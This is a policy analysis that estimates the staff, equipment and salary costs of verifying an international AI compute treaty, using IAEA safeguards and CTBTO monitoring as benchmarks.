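The IAEA's regular budget for 2026 is €442.1 million, of which €171.4 million goes to nuclear verification, according to *The Agency’s Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025). About €150 million of that pays for applying safeguards. The rest covers management, a share of the Agency's common services and smaller verification jobs.

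The Agency also lists €51 million of verification work and equipment that the regular budget does not cover, and hopes donors will pay for it. Voluntary money cannot fund inspections directly, so it usually goes to equipment, software, training and specialists on loan. If donors paid for everything on the list, verification spending would total about €224 million, almost a quarter of it from voluntary contributions.

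Across the whole Agency, pay and benefits take up 74% of the operating budget, and travel and equipment take up 4% each. The safeguards department probably spends a larger share on travel and equipment because its staff visit many sites. The Agency's €324 million payroll, divided among its roughly 2,560 employees in 2021, comes to about €127,000 per person. If pay takes up the same share of the €150 million safeguards budget, the department employs around 900 people, though the true figure could easily be 100 higher or lower.

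Probably no more than a third of the department's staff are designated inspectors, whom the states they visit have agreed to admit. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the Agency's inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023. That would occupy 280 inspectors for 50 days each, or 140 for 100 days each. Much of the department's other work takes place at headquarters and in laboratories, where staff study satellite images, measure samples, maintain cameras and check states' accounts.

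In 2024 the Agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, according to the IAEA. Dividing the verification budget by these workloads gives three averages:

- about €57,000 per field activity
- about €132,000 per site
- about €12,000 per day in the field

The budget and workload figures come from different years, but neither has changed much. The verification budget was the same in 2025, when inspectors carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). That year the Agency also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals, collected nearly 1,000 samples and bought more than 2,800 satellite images.

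One more visit probably costs well under €20,000, far less than the average of €57,000 per field activity. A typical activity takes four or five days of inspectors' time, which costs perhaps €3,000 in pay. Travel would add only €6,000 per activity even if inspectors used the whole Agency's travel budget of €18.2 million. The estimate also allows some time for preparation and a report. Most of the €57,000 pays for work that continues however many visits there are, so halving the visits would save far less than half the budget.

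The Agency also spreads its effort unevenly across sites, which average a little over two visits a year. It aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of plutonium in spent fuel within three months, and a comparable loss of natural uranium within a year. Plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium need far more attention than a store of natural uranium.

To set priorities within a country, analysts identify every route by which it could obtain material for a bomb, such as diverting declared fuel, misusing a declared plant or building a secret one. They then estimate whether each route would take up to two years, two to five years, or longer. Inspectors check short routes and those involving the most sensitive material more often and more intensively. The Agency had applied the latest version of this method to 45 states by mid-2025, and almost all of them needed no more field visits than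 before, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). An AI secretariat could use the same reasoning to send its inspectors mainly to the largest clusters, where a forbidden training run would take the least time.

A single suspected violator can also take up a large part of the staff. To verify the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the IAEA set up an office of more than 250 people, moving most of them from other parts of the safeguards department without permanently replacing them. The IAEA (2026) told its Board of Governors that it had stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026. The stoppage will make this year's averages harder to compare with earlier ones.

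The biggest problem with using these figures for AI is that the IAEA inspects relatively little in the countries that matter most. The United States, China and the three other nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards only at selected facilities. An AI treaty would have to cover American and Chinese data centres fully, and neither government would accept the other's selection. An average from sites mostly in states without nuclear weapons could therefore be much too low for AI.

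### Which reforms reduced inspection work

Years of nearly flat budgets have pushed the IAEA to find ways to save inspectors' time. A statistical analysis of the Agency's published figures for 1980 to 2022 tested three possible sources of savings: simpler inspection arrangements for states that have earned the Agency's confidence, remote transmission of data from cameras and sensors, and voluntary contributions from member states.

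The analysis measured inspection work in person-days, each defined as one inspector having access to a site for up to eight hours. It used linear regression to separate the effect of the reforms from other influences on the workload, including the number of nuclear facilities, the amount of material and the number of states with more demanding agreements.

Only the simpler arrangements, called integrated safeguards, were associated with less inspection, about 176 fewer person-days a year for each additional state under them. To qualify, a state must accept an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors access to more places and information. The Agency then looks for signs of undeclared nuclear work, usually for several years. If it is satisfied, it can relax some routine checks, for example by verifying a power reactor's spent fuel once a year instead of every three months.

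Integrated safeguards plausibly reduce inspection work, but probably not by as much as 176 person-days per state each year. In 2024 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities in 75 states, which is the condition for integrated safeguards. Saving 176 person-days in each would total about 13,000 a year, almost as many as inspectors now spend in the field. In 2004, specialists estimated that integrated safeguards would save around 5% of all person-days, and around 20% at reactors and ordinary fuel factories.

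The regression had only about forty annual data points, and most of its variables rose together over time, so the estimated effect of one change could easily include the effects of another. The effect was also unclear when the analysis counted inspections instead of person-days, and it reappeared only in a narrower model that left out the main causes of the growing workload.

Voluntary contributions had no detectable effect on person-days. Remote data transmission was associated with slightly more inspection, even though the IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved it 277 person-days in 2010. This may be because the Agency installs the equipment where its workload is already growing, such as at large new plants. Remote monitoring may also improve the evidence without reducing the number of visits. The Agency's cameras and sensors helped it keep track of material in Ukraine when inspectors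 could not reach some sites, a benefit that would not appear in a count of person-days.

An AI secretariat should therefore be cautious about assuming that sensors will replace inspectors. It should also expect its workload to be heaviest at the start. In the regression, states with an Additional Protocol required more inspection, and savings came only after the Agency gained confidence in them. Under a new AI treaty, every member would go through that expensive stage at the same time.

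### The test-ban monitoring network

The CTBTO's International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities in 89 countries when it is complete. Three of its four technologies pick up waves from an explosion, while the fourth looks for radioactive traces, which can show that the explosion was nuclear. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the position at the end of 2025:

| Facilities | What they detect | Planned | Certified |
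|---|---|---:|---:|
| Primary seismic stations | Tremors in the ground | 50 | 45 |
| Auxiliary seismic stations | Tremors, to help locate an event | 120 | 110 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 | 11 |
| Infrasound stations | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some stations, gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Radioactivity in samples from the stations | 16 | 14 |
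| Total | | 337 | 307 |

Common estimates of the cost of building this system, including its data centre, are around $1 billion. That is roughly $3 million per certified facility, though an undersea station costs far more than a seismometer on land. Thirty years after the treaty opened for signature, 9% of the planned facilities still lack certification, which requires them to meet the technical specifications and perform well enough in operation. The CTBTO has not begun work on 13 of the stations.

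Local operators run the stations, and the CTBTO supports them with contracts, equipment and training. At the end of 2025, its contracts covered the testing or continued operation of 151 stations, 29 systems for detecting radioactive gases and 14 laboratories. Under the treaty, host countries must pay to run and maintain the auxiliary seismic stations. Some developing countries have struggled to do so, and the European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped keep those stations running.

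A sensor network needs constant repairs. In 2025 the CTBTO worked with operators and contractors on more than 130 stations, remotely or on site, and delivered 350 shipments to 63 host countries. It made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing. To prepare to repair one undersea cable at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, staff had to visit the site, test the equipment, order a new section of cable and check that a ship was suitable. They scheduled the repair for 2026.

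The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna by satellite, mobile networks, the internet and land lines. Software looks for signals at different stations that could have come from the same event, and estimates where and when it happened. Analysts then correct the results and publish a reviewed list of events. In 2025 the member states' technical experts approved a newer machine-learning program, NET-VISA, to produce the analysts' starting list. For radioactive traces, the centre models air movement to estimate where the material came from.

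The centre gives member states the raw data and its own analysis, and leaves them to judge whether a country has broken the treaty. This is closer to MIRI's plan for AI, under which each of the main powers would reach its own conclusions, than to the IAEA's practice of publishing a finding on each state.

At the end of 2025 the CTBTO had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts. Of these, 103 worked in the data centre, 78 in the monitoring system division and 33 on preparing for on-site inspections, while 4 checked the quality of the technical work. The other 107, about a third of the staff, did no verification work. They worked in administration, law, external relations and similar jobs, and an AI secretariat would need lawyers and accountants too.

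The CTBTO's budget for 2026 is $80.6 million plus €58.7 million, split between two currencies to limit the damage from exchange-rate changes. The official total of $139.3 million counts each euro as one dollar. At $1.15 to the euro, the total would be about $148 million.

The CTBTO spent $158 million in 2025, although its budget for that year was also $139.3 million. It could spend more because it drew on money from earlier years, including $23.5 million from a fund for capital investment. It needs such a fund because much of its equipment is wearing out. During 2025 it completed 13 projects to replace or renovate equipment and had another 49 under way. At 13 a year, it would need about 25 years to renew all the certified stations and gas-detection systems. The CTBTO has so far extended the life of major equipment, but it warns that it cannot do so indefinitely.

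### Labour-heavy and equipment-heavy verification

The two cost structures compare as follows. The IAEA staff figure and the CTBTO pay share are rough estimates, and the pay share is based on the assumption that a CTBTO employee costs about as much as an IAEA employee.

| | IAEA nuclear verification | CTBTO |
|---|---|---|
| Regular budget, 2026 | €171.4 million | $80.6 million plus €58.7 million |
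| Staff | About 900 | 325 |
| Share of budget spent on pay | 74% (whole Agency) | About a third |
| Main activity | About 3,000 field verifications a year | 307 certified facilities |
| Average cost per site or facility | €132,000 | $454,000 |

The last row does not show that inspection is cheaper than monitoring, because a CTBTO station monitors a huge area for explosions all year round, while the IAEA may visit a site for a few days. The CTBTO's average also includes its preparations for on-site inspections and its work to win more ratifications.

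A more important difference is when the money is needed. An inspectorate can start small, send out its first teams as soon as they are trained, and grow as more sites come under the treaty. Its main costs are then pay and travel, which recur every year. A sensor network needs most of its money before it can produce reliable results, and another large sum when the equipment wears out. Between those two points, its running costs can look reassuringly low.

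When money is short, an inspectorate can leave jobs empty, but the work suffers fairly soon. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) reports that 199 of the agency's 1,335 regular professional posts were vacant in June 2025, partly because budget constraints had delayed recruitment. A monitoring network can postpone replacing its sensors for years without much visible harm, until several fail at once.

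The IAEA relies mainly on people for inspection, but it has some of the same trouble with equipment and also needs a plan for replacing it. Its safeguards department uses about 55,600 items, which cost more than €259 million to buy, or one and a half times the annual verification budget. The department expects that, from the late 2020s, replacing equipment will take more money than it has received in the past. If the average item lasts ten years, replacements cost about €26 million a year, but the 2026 regular budget includes less than €19 million for equipment across the entire Agency, apart from a small capital fund.

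As with IAEA inspections, the cost of counting AI chips, tracing cables, checking seals and questioning operators would depend mainly on how many sites inspectors visit, how often and for how long. Reviewing the code for a training run is similar, but it needs more expensive specialists, who would have to repeat the review for each new run. The chip register needs secure software at the start, then permanent staff to investigate entries that do not match.

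Remote monitoring of data centres, like the test-ban network, would require upfront spending, because a secretariat would have to design, test and install meters for electricity or network traffic before they produced any evidence. Searching for undeclared data centres also resembles test-ban monitoring, because analysts combine weak evidence from many places. The search should need less capital, though, since the secretariat could buy commercial satellite images, as the IAEA does, instead of launching satellites.

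AI monitoring would be more expensive than the comparison with the test-ban network suggests, because it would need a good deal of inspection labour as well as equipment. Seismic waves travel around the world, so a country that switches off its own stations still risks detection by stations elsewhere. If an operator bypasses a meter on a data centre's internal network, meters in other countries cannot detect this, so inspectors have to visit and look for tampering.

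AI hardware also changes much faster than seismic equipment. A seismometer can remain useful for decades, whereas a device built for one generation of chips and network cables may not fit the next. Suppose a secretariat installs $200,000 of equipment at each of 500 data centres, or $100 million in total. If the equipment lasts 20 years, replacing it costs an average of $5 million a year. If it lasts only four years, the cost is $25 million a year, before repairs or visits. Simple meters outside the servers, such as electricity meters, would probably last longer than devices that analyse the traffic between chips.

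Model testing needs little permanent equipment if evaluators rent computing power or use the developer's, but they have to start again with each new model. The number of tests would depend on how often companies release models, and the secretariat could not control that unless the treaty limited releases.

A secretariat that relies on monitoring equipment would also need permission to save money from one year to the next. The CTBTO had a surplus of $26.1 million from 2022 and 2023, and its members agreed to give up $12.4 million of it, including $9.9 million for maintaining the monitoring network. That helped, but equipment wears out whether or not there is a surplus. An AI treaty could require members to pay a fixed amount into a replacement fund each year, starting when the secretariat installs its first meters.

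## How many people and how much money AI verification would take

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, estimated that inspecting the most advanced AI chips would cost less than nuclear safeguards or roughly as much, with "roughly as much" covering anything up to ten times the nuclear cost. Baker, who did most of the work as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, warned that the calculations were extremely rough. They are still a useful starting point because a reader can replace each assumption with a newer figure.

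### Baker's comparison with nuclear inspection

On Baker's figures, an agency of the IAEA's size could visit every large data centre in the world several times a year. The IAEA was carrying out about 2,900 inspections a year around 2020, and the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, only some of which held advanced AI chips.

Baker also compared the output lost during nuclear and AI inspections. If nuclear plants lose two days of production a year to inspections, that is about 0.002% of world output. For AI, Baker assumed that checking one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Even if AI chips produced everything in the world economy, the loss would be 0.006% of world output.

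The last comparison was the number of items to examine, which Baker calculated with a sampling formula:

chips to examine per year = *F* × log(1 − *p*) ÷ log(1 − *M*/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of chips in the world, *M* is the number a cheat would need, *p* is the desired chance of catching the cheat, and *F* is how many times a year inspectors repeat the inspection. Baker assumed 2.5 billion chips, far more than existed, and a violation that needs 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. To have a 90% chance of detecting it, inspectors would have to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. By Baker's estimate, IAEA inspectors examine about 140,000 items and 25,000 seals.

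The number of chips has grown quickly since 2023 but remains far below 2.5 billion. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, roughly triple the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Another year at that pace would bring the total to about 48 million.

A count of data centres gives a slightly lower figure. In late November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, listed 99 large AI data centres with 15.7 gigawatts of power for their computers. The five largest hold about 1.1 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that density, all 99 would hold about 17 million. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the world total would be about 37 million. The estimates below use 40 million.

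With 40 million chips in the world and a violation that needs 10,000 of them, inspectors would have to examine only about 9,200 chips to check the whole world once. A yearly check would be too infrequent, because 10,000 H100s can finish a 10^25-operation training run in about a month. Monthly checks would bring the total to 110,000 chips a year, which is still at the low end of Baker's range. Baker's sampling argument therefore still holds well, at least for violations that need thousands of chips.

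### Why the threshold matters so much

MIRI's draft treaty covers every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. To have the same 90% chance of noticing 16 missing chips, inspectors would have to examine more than five million chips in a single check, or about one in seven of all the chips in the world. At ten minutes per chip, that would take over 100,000 person-days, compared with about 190 for a single check for 10,000 missing chips.

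Scher and colleagues chose the low threshold because 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations, the limit above which the treaty bans training. They also considered it high enough to spare hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. They concede that smaller clusters are harder to find, and that finding those with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult.

As chips improve, the threshold will also cover clusters with fewer chips. One of Google's TPUv7 chips performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so seven of them exceed the threshold. Unless the treaty's members raise the threshold, the number of covered clusters will grow even if customers keep buying the same number of chips.

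A threshold for "frontier" data centres cannot be very high either. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100s, only 7% of that of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A limit based on the largest American sites would leave out Horinger, and the US would hardly accept that.

### Two staffing estimates

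A simple formula gives the number of inspectors:

inspectors = sites × visits per year × person-days per visit ÷ field days per inspector

Nobody has a full list of sites, so we have to estimate their number from the total of 40 million H100-equivalents. The 99 known large sites hold about 17 million. If another 100 large sites hold 100,000 each and 1,000 medium sites hold 11,000 each, that leaves two million, or 5% of the total, for small clusters. If these average 100 H100-equivalents, there would be 20,000 of them.

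Large sites get monthly visits of ten person-days. At ten minutes per chip, checking a sample of 300 takes about six person-days, which leaves four for records, seals and cables. If 1% of a site's chips were missing, a sample of that size would usually reveal it, so the secretariat could report on each site separately. Medium sites get four visits a year of four person-days each, and small clusters get one visit a year of two person-days. Each inspector spends 80 days a year in the field, within the range the IAEA's workload suggests.

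| | Sites | Visits a year | Person-days per visit | Person-days a year | Inspectors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large sites | 200 | 12 | 10 | 24,000 | 300 |
| Medium sites | 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 16,000 | 200 |
| Small clusters | 20,000 | 1 | 2 | 40,000 | 500 |
| All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | 21,200 | | | 80,000 | 1,000 |

A treaty limited to frontier sites would need about 300 inspectors and 1.7 times as much field work as IAEA inspectors did in 2023. A treaty with MIRI's threshold would need about 1,000 inspectors and 5.7 times as much field work. Both meet Baker's standard of less than ten times the nuclear figure, although the second needs more than three times as many inspectors as the first.

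The frontier estimate is the more reliable of the two. Epoch AI's 90% range for its coverage is 30% to 79%. If the missing sites were as large as the known ones, there would be 125 to 330 large sites, which would need 190 to 500 inspectors. Visiting every three months instead of monthly would cut the base figure from 300 inspectors to 100. If inspectors managed only 50 field days a year, the base figure would rise to 480. The secretariat would deal with few owners, because five companies held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, by Epoch's count.

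The estimate for all clusters could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because nobody knows how many small clusters exist. If they hold only 1% of the world's capacity, there are 4,000 of them and the total falls to 600 inspectors. If they hold 10% and average 50 H100-equivalents each, there are 80,000 of them and the treaty needs 2,500 inspectors.

MIRI's draft would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents into larger monitored buildings, where their owners could use them remotely. If 200 such buildings replaced the 20,000 small clusters and received the same visits as medium sites, the total number of inspectors would fall to 540. But supervising the move, at two person-days per cluster, would take 40,000 person-days, or 500 inspectors working 80 days each within the 120 days that the treaty text allows. An appendix to the draft more realistically allows up to two years for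 the smallest clusters.

Even monthly visits would be far too infrequent to stop some violations. By Scher and colleagues' figures, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could pass 10^24 operations in about three hours. An inspector who arrived three weeks later might find evidence of the run, but the model would already exist. MIRI's draft therefore requires continuous on-site monitoring by people, equipment or both. Scher and colleagues note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

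Two resident inspectors cannot cover a site on nights and weekends. Staffing one post around the clock takes 1,095 eight-hour shifts a year, or about five people, so one post at each of 200 large sites would require about 1,000 residents. Most of them would spend their shifts watching screens, which is a poor use of scarce engineers. Trained guards could do much of this work if they had specialists to call.

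The IAEA pays its employees an average of about $146,000, at $1.15 to the euro, and pay takes up 74% of its budget. Each inspector needs about two colleagues at headquarters and in laboratories. If the same figures held for the secretariat, the frontier case would cost about $180 million a year. The case with all clusters would cost about $590 million, falling to $320 million once the small clusters have moved. Round-the-clock residents at the large sites would add $150 million in pay. If the secretariat had to pay twice the IAEA's average to attract AI engineers, the frontier case would cost about $310 million.

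These figures leave out two large tasks, inspecting chip factories and inspecting AI developers, which *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists alongside data centre inspections. Keeping two people on duty at all times at each of 20 factories would take about 200 staff. If inspecting each training run that needs approval under MIRI's draft took two inspectors four days, every thousand runs a year would require another 100 inspectors.

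### Equipment and computing power

Baker's comparison with the IAEA covers only inspections. Baker expected the monitoring features built into chips to have their own costs and thought research could make them acceptable. These costs could easily exceed the inspectors' pay.

Epoch estimates that the servers and networks of an AI data centre cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, which comes to about $400 billion for the 99 large sites. If tamper-resistant monitoring devices added 1% to that, they would cost $4 billion, more than twenty times the annual budget of the frontier case. No secretariat modelled on the IAEA could pay this. Either the operators would have to buy the devices, or the secretariat would have to accept weaker evidence from a few meters per building. At $1 million per building, basic meters for 200 sites would cost $200 million.

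The secretariat would also need secure computers to test models and repeat parts of declared training runs. Repeating 0.1% of the computation at the 99 sites would take 0.1% of their capacity, or about 16 megawatts. At Epoch's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, including the building, this cluster would cost about $600 million. Replacing its servers every four years would cost another $100 million a year. Repeating only 0.01% would cost a tenth as much. Inspectors could borrow the operator's chips for almost nothing, but a cheating operator could then tamper with the test.

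### Research on methods that do not yet exist

Some of this equipment is not ready to buy at any price. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reviewed the research and interviewed 18 experts. They described six largely independent layers of verification:

- security features inside AI chips, which could keep a protected log of what the chips do
- network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips
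- sensors that measure power use and similar signals, to check whether the declared work accounts for all of a site's activity
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

In principle, each layer could verify compliance by itself if states built it fully. The last three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they keep the secret. The three technical layers can probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems. For example, engineers still have to design suitable taps and tamper-proof server enclosures, and find a way to detect code that an operator wrote to fool a partial re-run.

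Verification technology was still immature in 2026. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that those most needed for a treaty were the least developed. Software could recognize AI training from power and network data with 95% accuracy when the operator cooperated, but nobody had systematically tested it against an operator who disguised the work. There was no working prototype of a meter built into a chip, and Ansari cites an estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Chips with these meters might therefore not be common until the early 2030s, so a treaty signed before then would have to depend mainly on people and add-on equipment.

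Baker and colleagues list funding among the unsolved problems, and suggest that AI institutes, philanthropists and the US military research agency DARPA could provide it. A programme of 100 engineers at $500,000 each, including equipment, would cost $50 million a year. That is about three times what US foundations gave to all AI governance and policy work in an average year between 2018 and 2023. It is also a little over 1% of the $4 billion for monitoring devices, so a year of research would pay for itself if it made the devices that much cheaper.

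### What a pilot inspection should measure

Baker and colleagues recommend pilot programmes, which could start with companies that volunteer or with national AI institutes. A useful pilot would include at least one site with around 100,000 H100-equivalents and several university or company clusters near the lower threshold. Inspectors would record how many person-days each visit took, how long it took to check a chip, and how many other chips had to stop during the check, a number that Baker and colleagues could only guess was 100.

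They should also record false alarms. If one visit in ten to a large site turns up a mismatch that the operator cannot explain at once, and each takes 50 person-days to resolve, the average visit requires five more person-days and the frontier case needs 450 inspectors instead of 300.

Another team would have to plant violations to measure how often inspectors miss them, for instance by swapping chips, hiding a server room or disguising a training run as customer service. If the inspectors found all of 30 planted violations, the organizers could be 95% confident that the miss rate for similar tricks was below 10%. A rival government's experts should design the tricks, because a team that wanted the inspectors to succeed might choose easy ones.

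The largest uncertainty in the estimate for MIRI's threshold is how many small clusters exist, and visits to volunteers cannot show that. One country could find out by combining sales records, compulsory reporting and visits to a random sample of universities, companies and public agencies. If the worldwide count were closer to 80,000 than to 4,000, negotiators would have good reason to raise the threshold before hiring anyone.

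## Whether an international body can attract and keep AI experts

On the estimates above, an inspectorate for frontier data centres would employ about 900 people, a third of them inspectors. Perhaps 150 of the 900 would need skills that AI companies compete for, such as distributed training, chip design and model evaluation. The secretariat would have to hire these people on public-sector salaries and keep them long enough to learn the job. It would also have to stop them from favouring companies they used to work for or hope to join.

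### How the UN sets pay

The IAEA and most UN organizations follow pay rules set by the International Civil Service Commission (ICSC). Under the Noblemaire principle, which dates from the League of Nations, international salaries should be high enough to attract people from the country with the best-paid national civil service. The UN has used the US federal service for this comparison since 1945, as casquebleu explains in *Are UN staff actually overpaid?*

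Net pay for UN professionals in New York is meant to be 10% to 20% higher than that of comparable US federal employees in Washington, after adjusting for living costs. The target is 15%, and the International Civil Service Commission changes salaries if the margin falls to 13% or rises to 17%, according to FICSA's *UN Pay and Benefits Review Reaches Next Stage* (2026). FICSA is a federation of UN staff associations, so it has an interest in the outcome of the review.

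The calculation for one employee goes like this:

1. The employee's grade and step determine a gross salary. A mid-level specialist is usually a P-4 and a senior one a P-5. A new P-4 has a gross salary of $109,324 in 2026.
2. The UN deducts its own internal tax, called staff assessment, at 17% on the first $50,000, 24% on the next $50,000 and 30% on the next. For the new P-4 this comes to $23,297, which leaves $86,027. Most countries do not tax the salary again. The United States taxes its own citizens, but the organizations generally reimburse them.
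3. The UN adds a post adjustment for the cost of living, a percentage of the net salary that varies by city.

The net salaries below come from ICSC's *Salary scale for the Professional and higher categories*. Austria's post adjustment was 54.2% in April 2026 (Balde, 2026, *Post adjustment classification memo for April 2026*) and did not change in May. Switzerland's rose to 90.7% in May (Pagan, 2026, *Post adjustment classification memo for May 2026*).

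| Grade | Net base salary | Net pay in Vienna | Net pay in Geneva |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P-4, first step | $86,027 | $132,700 | $164,100 |
| P-4, top step | $108,485 | $167,300 | $206,900 |
| P-5, first step | $103,165 | $159,100 | $196,700 |
| P-5, top step | $126,441 | $195,000 | $241,100 |

Pay in real vacancies is close to these figures. The IAEA offered a senior safeguards analyst a base of $103,165 plus a post adjustment of $53,749, according to ingo.work's *Senior Safeguards Analyst (State Declarations)(P5)*. The total is about $2,000 below the figure in the table because the adjustment changes with exchange rates. Employees pay for health insurance and a pension. In an example in Pagan's *Impact on the post adjustment classification of duty stations* (2026), a P-4 employee at the sixth step contributes $1,414 a month to the pension fund. Staff can also get a rental subsidy, help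 with school fees and the cost of moving.

The salary is tax-free, so a single person in California would need to earn roughly $200,000 before tax to take home as much as a new P-4 in Vienna, and roughly $250,000 to match a new P-5.

In 2025 the ICSC found that net pay was 26.0% higher at the OECD and 30.2% higher at the World Bank than in the UN system. Some of its members thought the comparison unfair, because the World Bank earns income while UN bodies depend on their members' contributions. Still, a new treaty body could stay outside the UN system and pay more, as these two organizations do. If it matched the World Bank's premium, it would pay a new P-5 in Vienna about $207,000 a year.

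UN pay is unlikely to catch up soon. In July 2026 the ICSC froze net pay in New York, which is the base for pay across the UN system, while it carries out a two-year study, according to FICSA's *ICSC agrees on the changes it will recommend to the General Assembly* (2026).

### What AI companies pay

Some published figures make the pay gap look small. The median base salary for research scientists is $295,000 at OpenAI and $300,000 at Anthropic, according to Zero G Talent's *Research Scientist Compensation Across Frontier Tech*, which draws on job advertisements and users' reports. The Anthropic figure rests on few reports. After taxes in California, $295,000 leaves a single person about $185,000, compared with $159,100 for a new P-5 in Vienna. Nvidia's 2025 advertisements for senior chip designers typically offered a similar base salary, around $170,000 to $310,000.

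Base salaries exclude shares, which are now worth more than salary at the leading companies. OpenAI's British subsidiary had 110 employees in 2025 and gave them £87 million in pay and £168 million in shares, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese report on the company's accounts. That averages £2.3 million each (about $3 million), up from £1.1 million the year before. Anthropic's staff cost it more than $100,000 per person per month, according to Hale's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026).

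Average pay at OpenAI's London office may be far above what a typical employee there gets, because the office includes sales and policy staff and the highest pay goes to AI researchers. But the cash alone averages about £790,000, so the job-board medians probably understate what experienced researchers earn. After British taxes, the average package there is worth about ten times a new P-5's pay in Vienna, if the shares keep their value.

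The offers that make headlines are much larger but go to very few people. Epoch AI's *Economics of superstar AI researchers* gives a rough range from $50,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a star. In July 2025 there were reports that Meta had offered signing bonuses of up to $100 million. The Chinese commentator 宁 (2026) writes in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that Meta's spokesman denied anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

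One possible explanation for these salaries is that companies set them by what they would lose if a rival hired the person. A researcher who prevents one failed training run can save tens of millions of dollars in computing costs, so a salary of a few million is cheap. This reasoning hardly applies to inspection. A secretariat needs people who can tell whether someone else's training run matches its description. Many competent engineers could do that, including those who would never be offered $30 million to make training more efficient.

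The secretariat could also raise pay only for the specialists it could not otherwise recruit. Giving 150 of them an extra $300,000 a year would cost $45 million, about a third of the cost of doubling everyone's pay in a frontier inspectorate. Since a reform agreed in 2015, UN rules have let organizations offer experts in highly specialized fields a recruitment incentive of up to 25% of net base salary. For a new P-5 this is about $26,000 a year, too little to compete with pay at OpenAI. An AI treaty would need its own rule to allow larger supplements, and lawyers and accountants on the ordinary scale might resent them.

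### Public bodies that have hired AI specialists

Governments can build good AI testing teams despite the pay gap, as the British government has done. When Ian Hogarth took charge of its Frontier AI Taskforce in 2023, the department had one frontier AI researcher. The taskforce became the AI Security Institute, which had more than 100 technical staff by 2025. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI.

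In 2025 the institute advertised technical jobs at between £65,000 and £145,000. The pay combined an ordinary civil service salary with a "technical talent allowance", which let the government pay specialists more without changing everyone else's scale. The maximum leaves about £89,000, or $117,000, after tax. A new P-4 in Vienna gets $132,700 before pension contributions. The UN scale therefore pays about as much as an institute that has hired over a hundred AI experts, although people often describe the scale as hopeless for hiring them.

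The comparison has limits. London has DeepMind, OpenAI's largest research office abroad and several strong universities nearby, so specialists can join the institute without moving. Most would have to move to Vienna to join the secretariat, often with a partner who needs a job there. The institute's researchers can publish much of their work and try out new ideas, whereas inspectors would spend a lot of time checking serial numbers and would have to keep most of what they learn secret. Some people also join a national institute to serve their country, and fewer may feel that way about an international secretariat.

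The European Union has had a harder time attracting and keeping AI experts. Its AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the AI Act, reported more than 125 staff in 2025, short of the planned 140. The total includes lawyers, economists and policy specialists, so the technical team was much smaller. The office hired many of its technologists as contract agents, who earn considerably less than a P-4, can usually stay for at most six years and must normally be EU citizens. The citizenship rule excludes most employees of the American companies the office supervises. An international secretariat could recruit from every member state.

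In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000. It still recruited Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's work on alignment, as its head of AI safety in 2024. Politics was a bigger problem than pay. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, soon after the change of administration. That month the government also prepared to dismiss probationary employees across the parent agency, which threatened the institute because a new organization's staff are mostly recent hires. People who accept low pay for the mission are likely to leave if the mission changes or their jobs are no longer safe.

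An international secretariat would probably have less trouble with changes of government, because no single government employs its staff, but budget problems could still make their jobs insecure. FICSA puts the savings from cutting the UN system's workforce in 2025 at over $1 billion.

The IAEA's vacancies also seem to come more from a lack of money than a lack of candidates. The IAEA reported receiving an average of 142 applications for each professional vacancy in the two years to June 2025. Over the same period, 249 regular professional staff left and 175 joined.

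Even with many applicants, an agency may not attract the right people. The IAEA employs 52 fewer professionals from the Far East and 31 fewer from North America than those regions' budget contributions would warrant. An AI secretariat would want to recruit heavily in both regions, because most of the leading AI companies are there.

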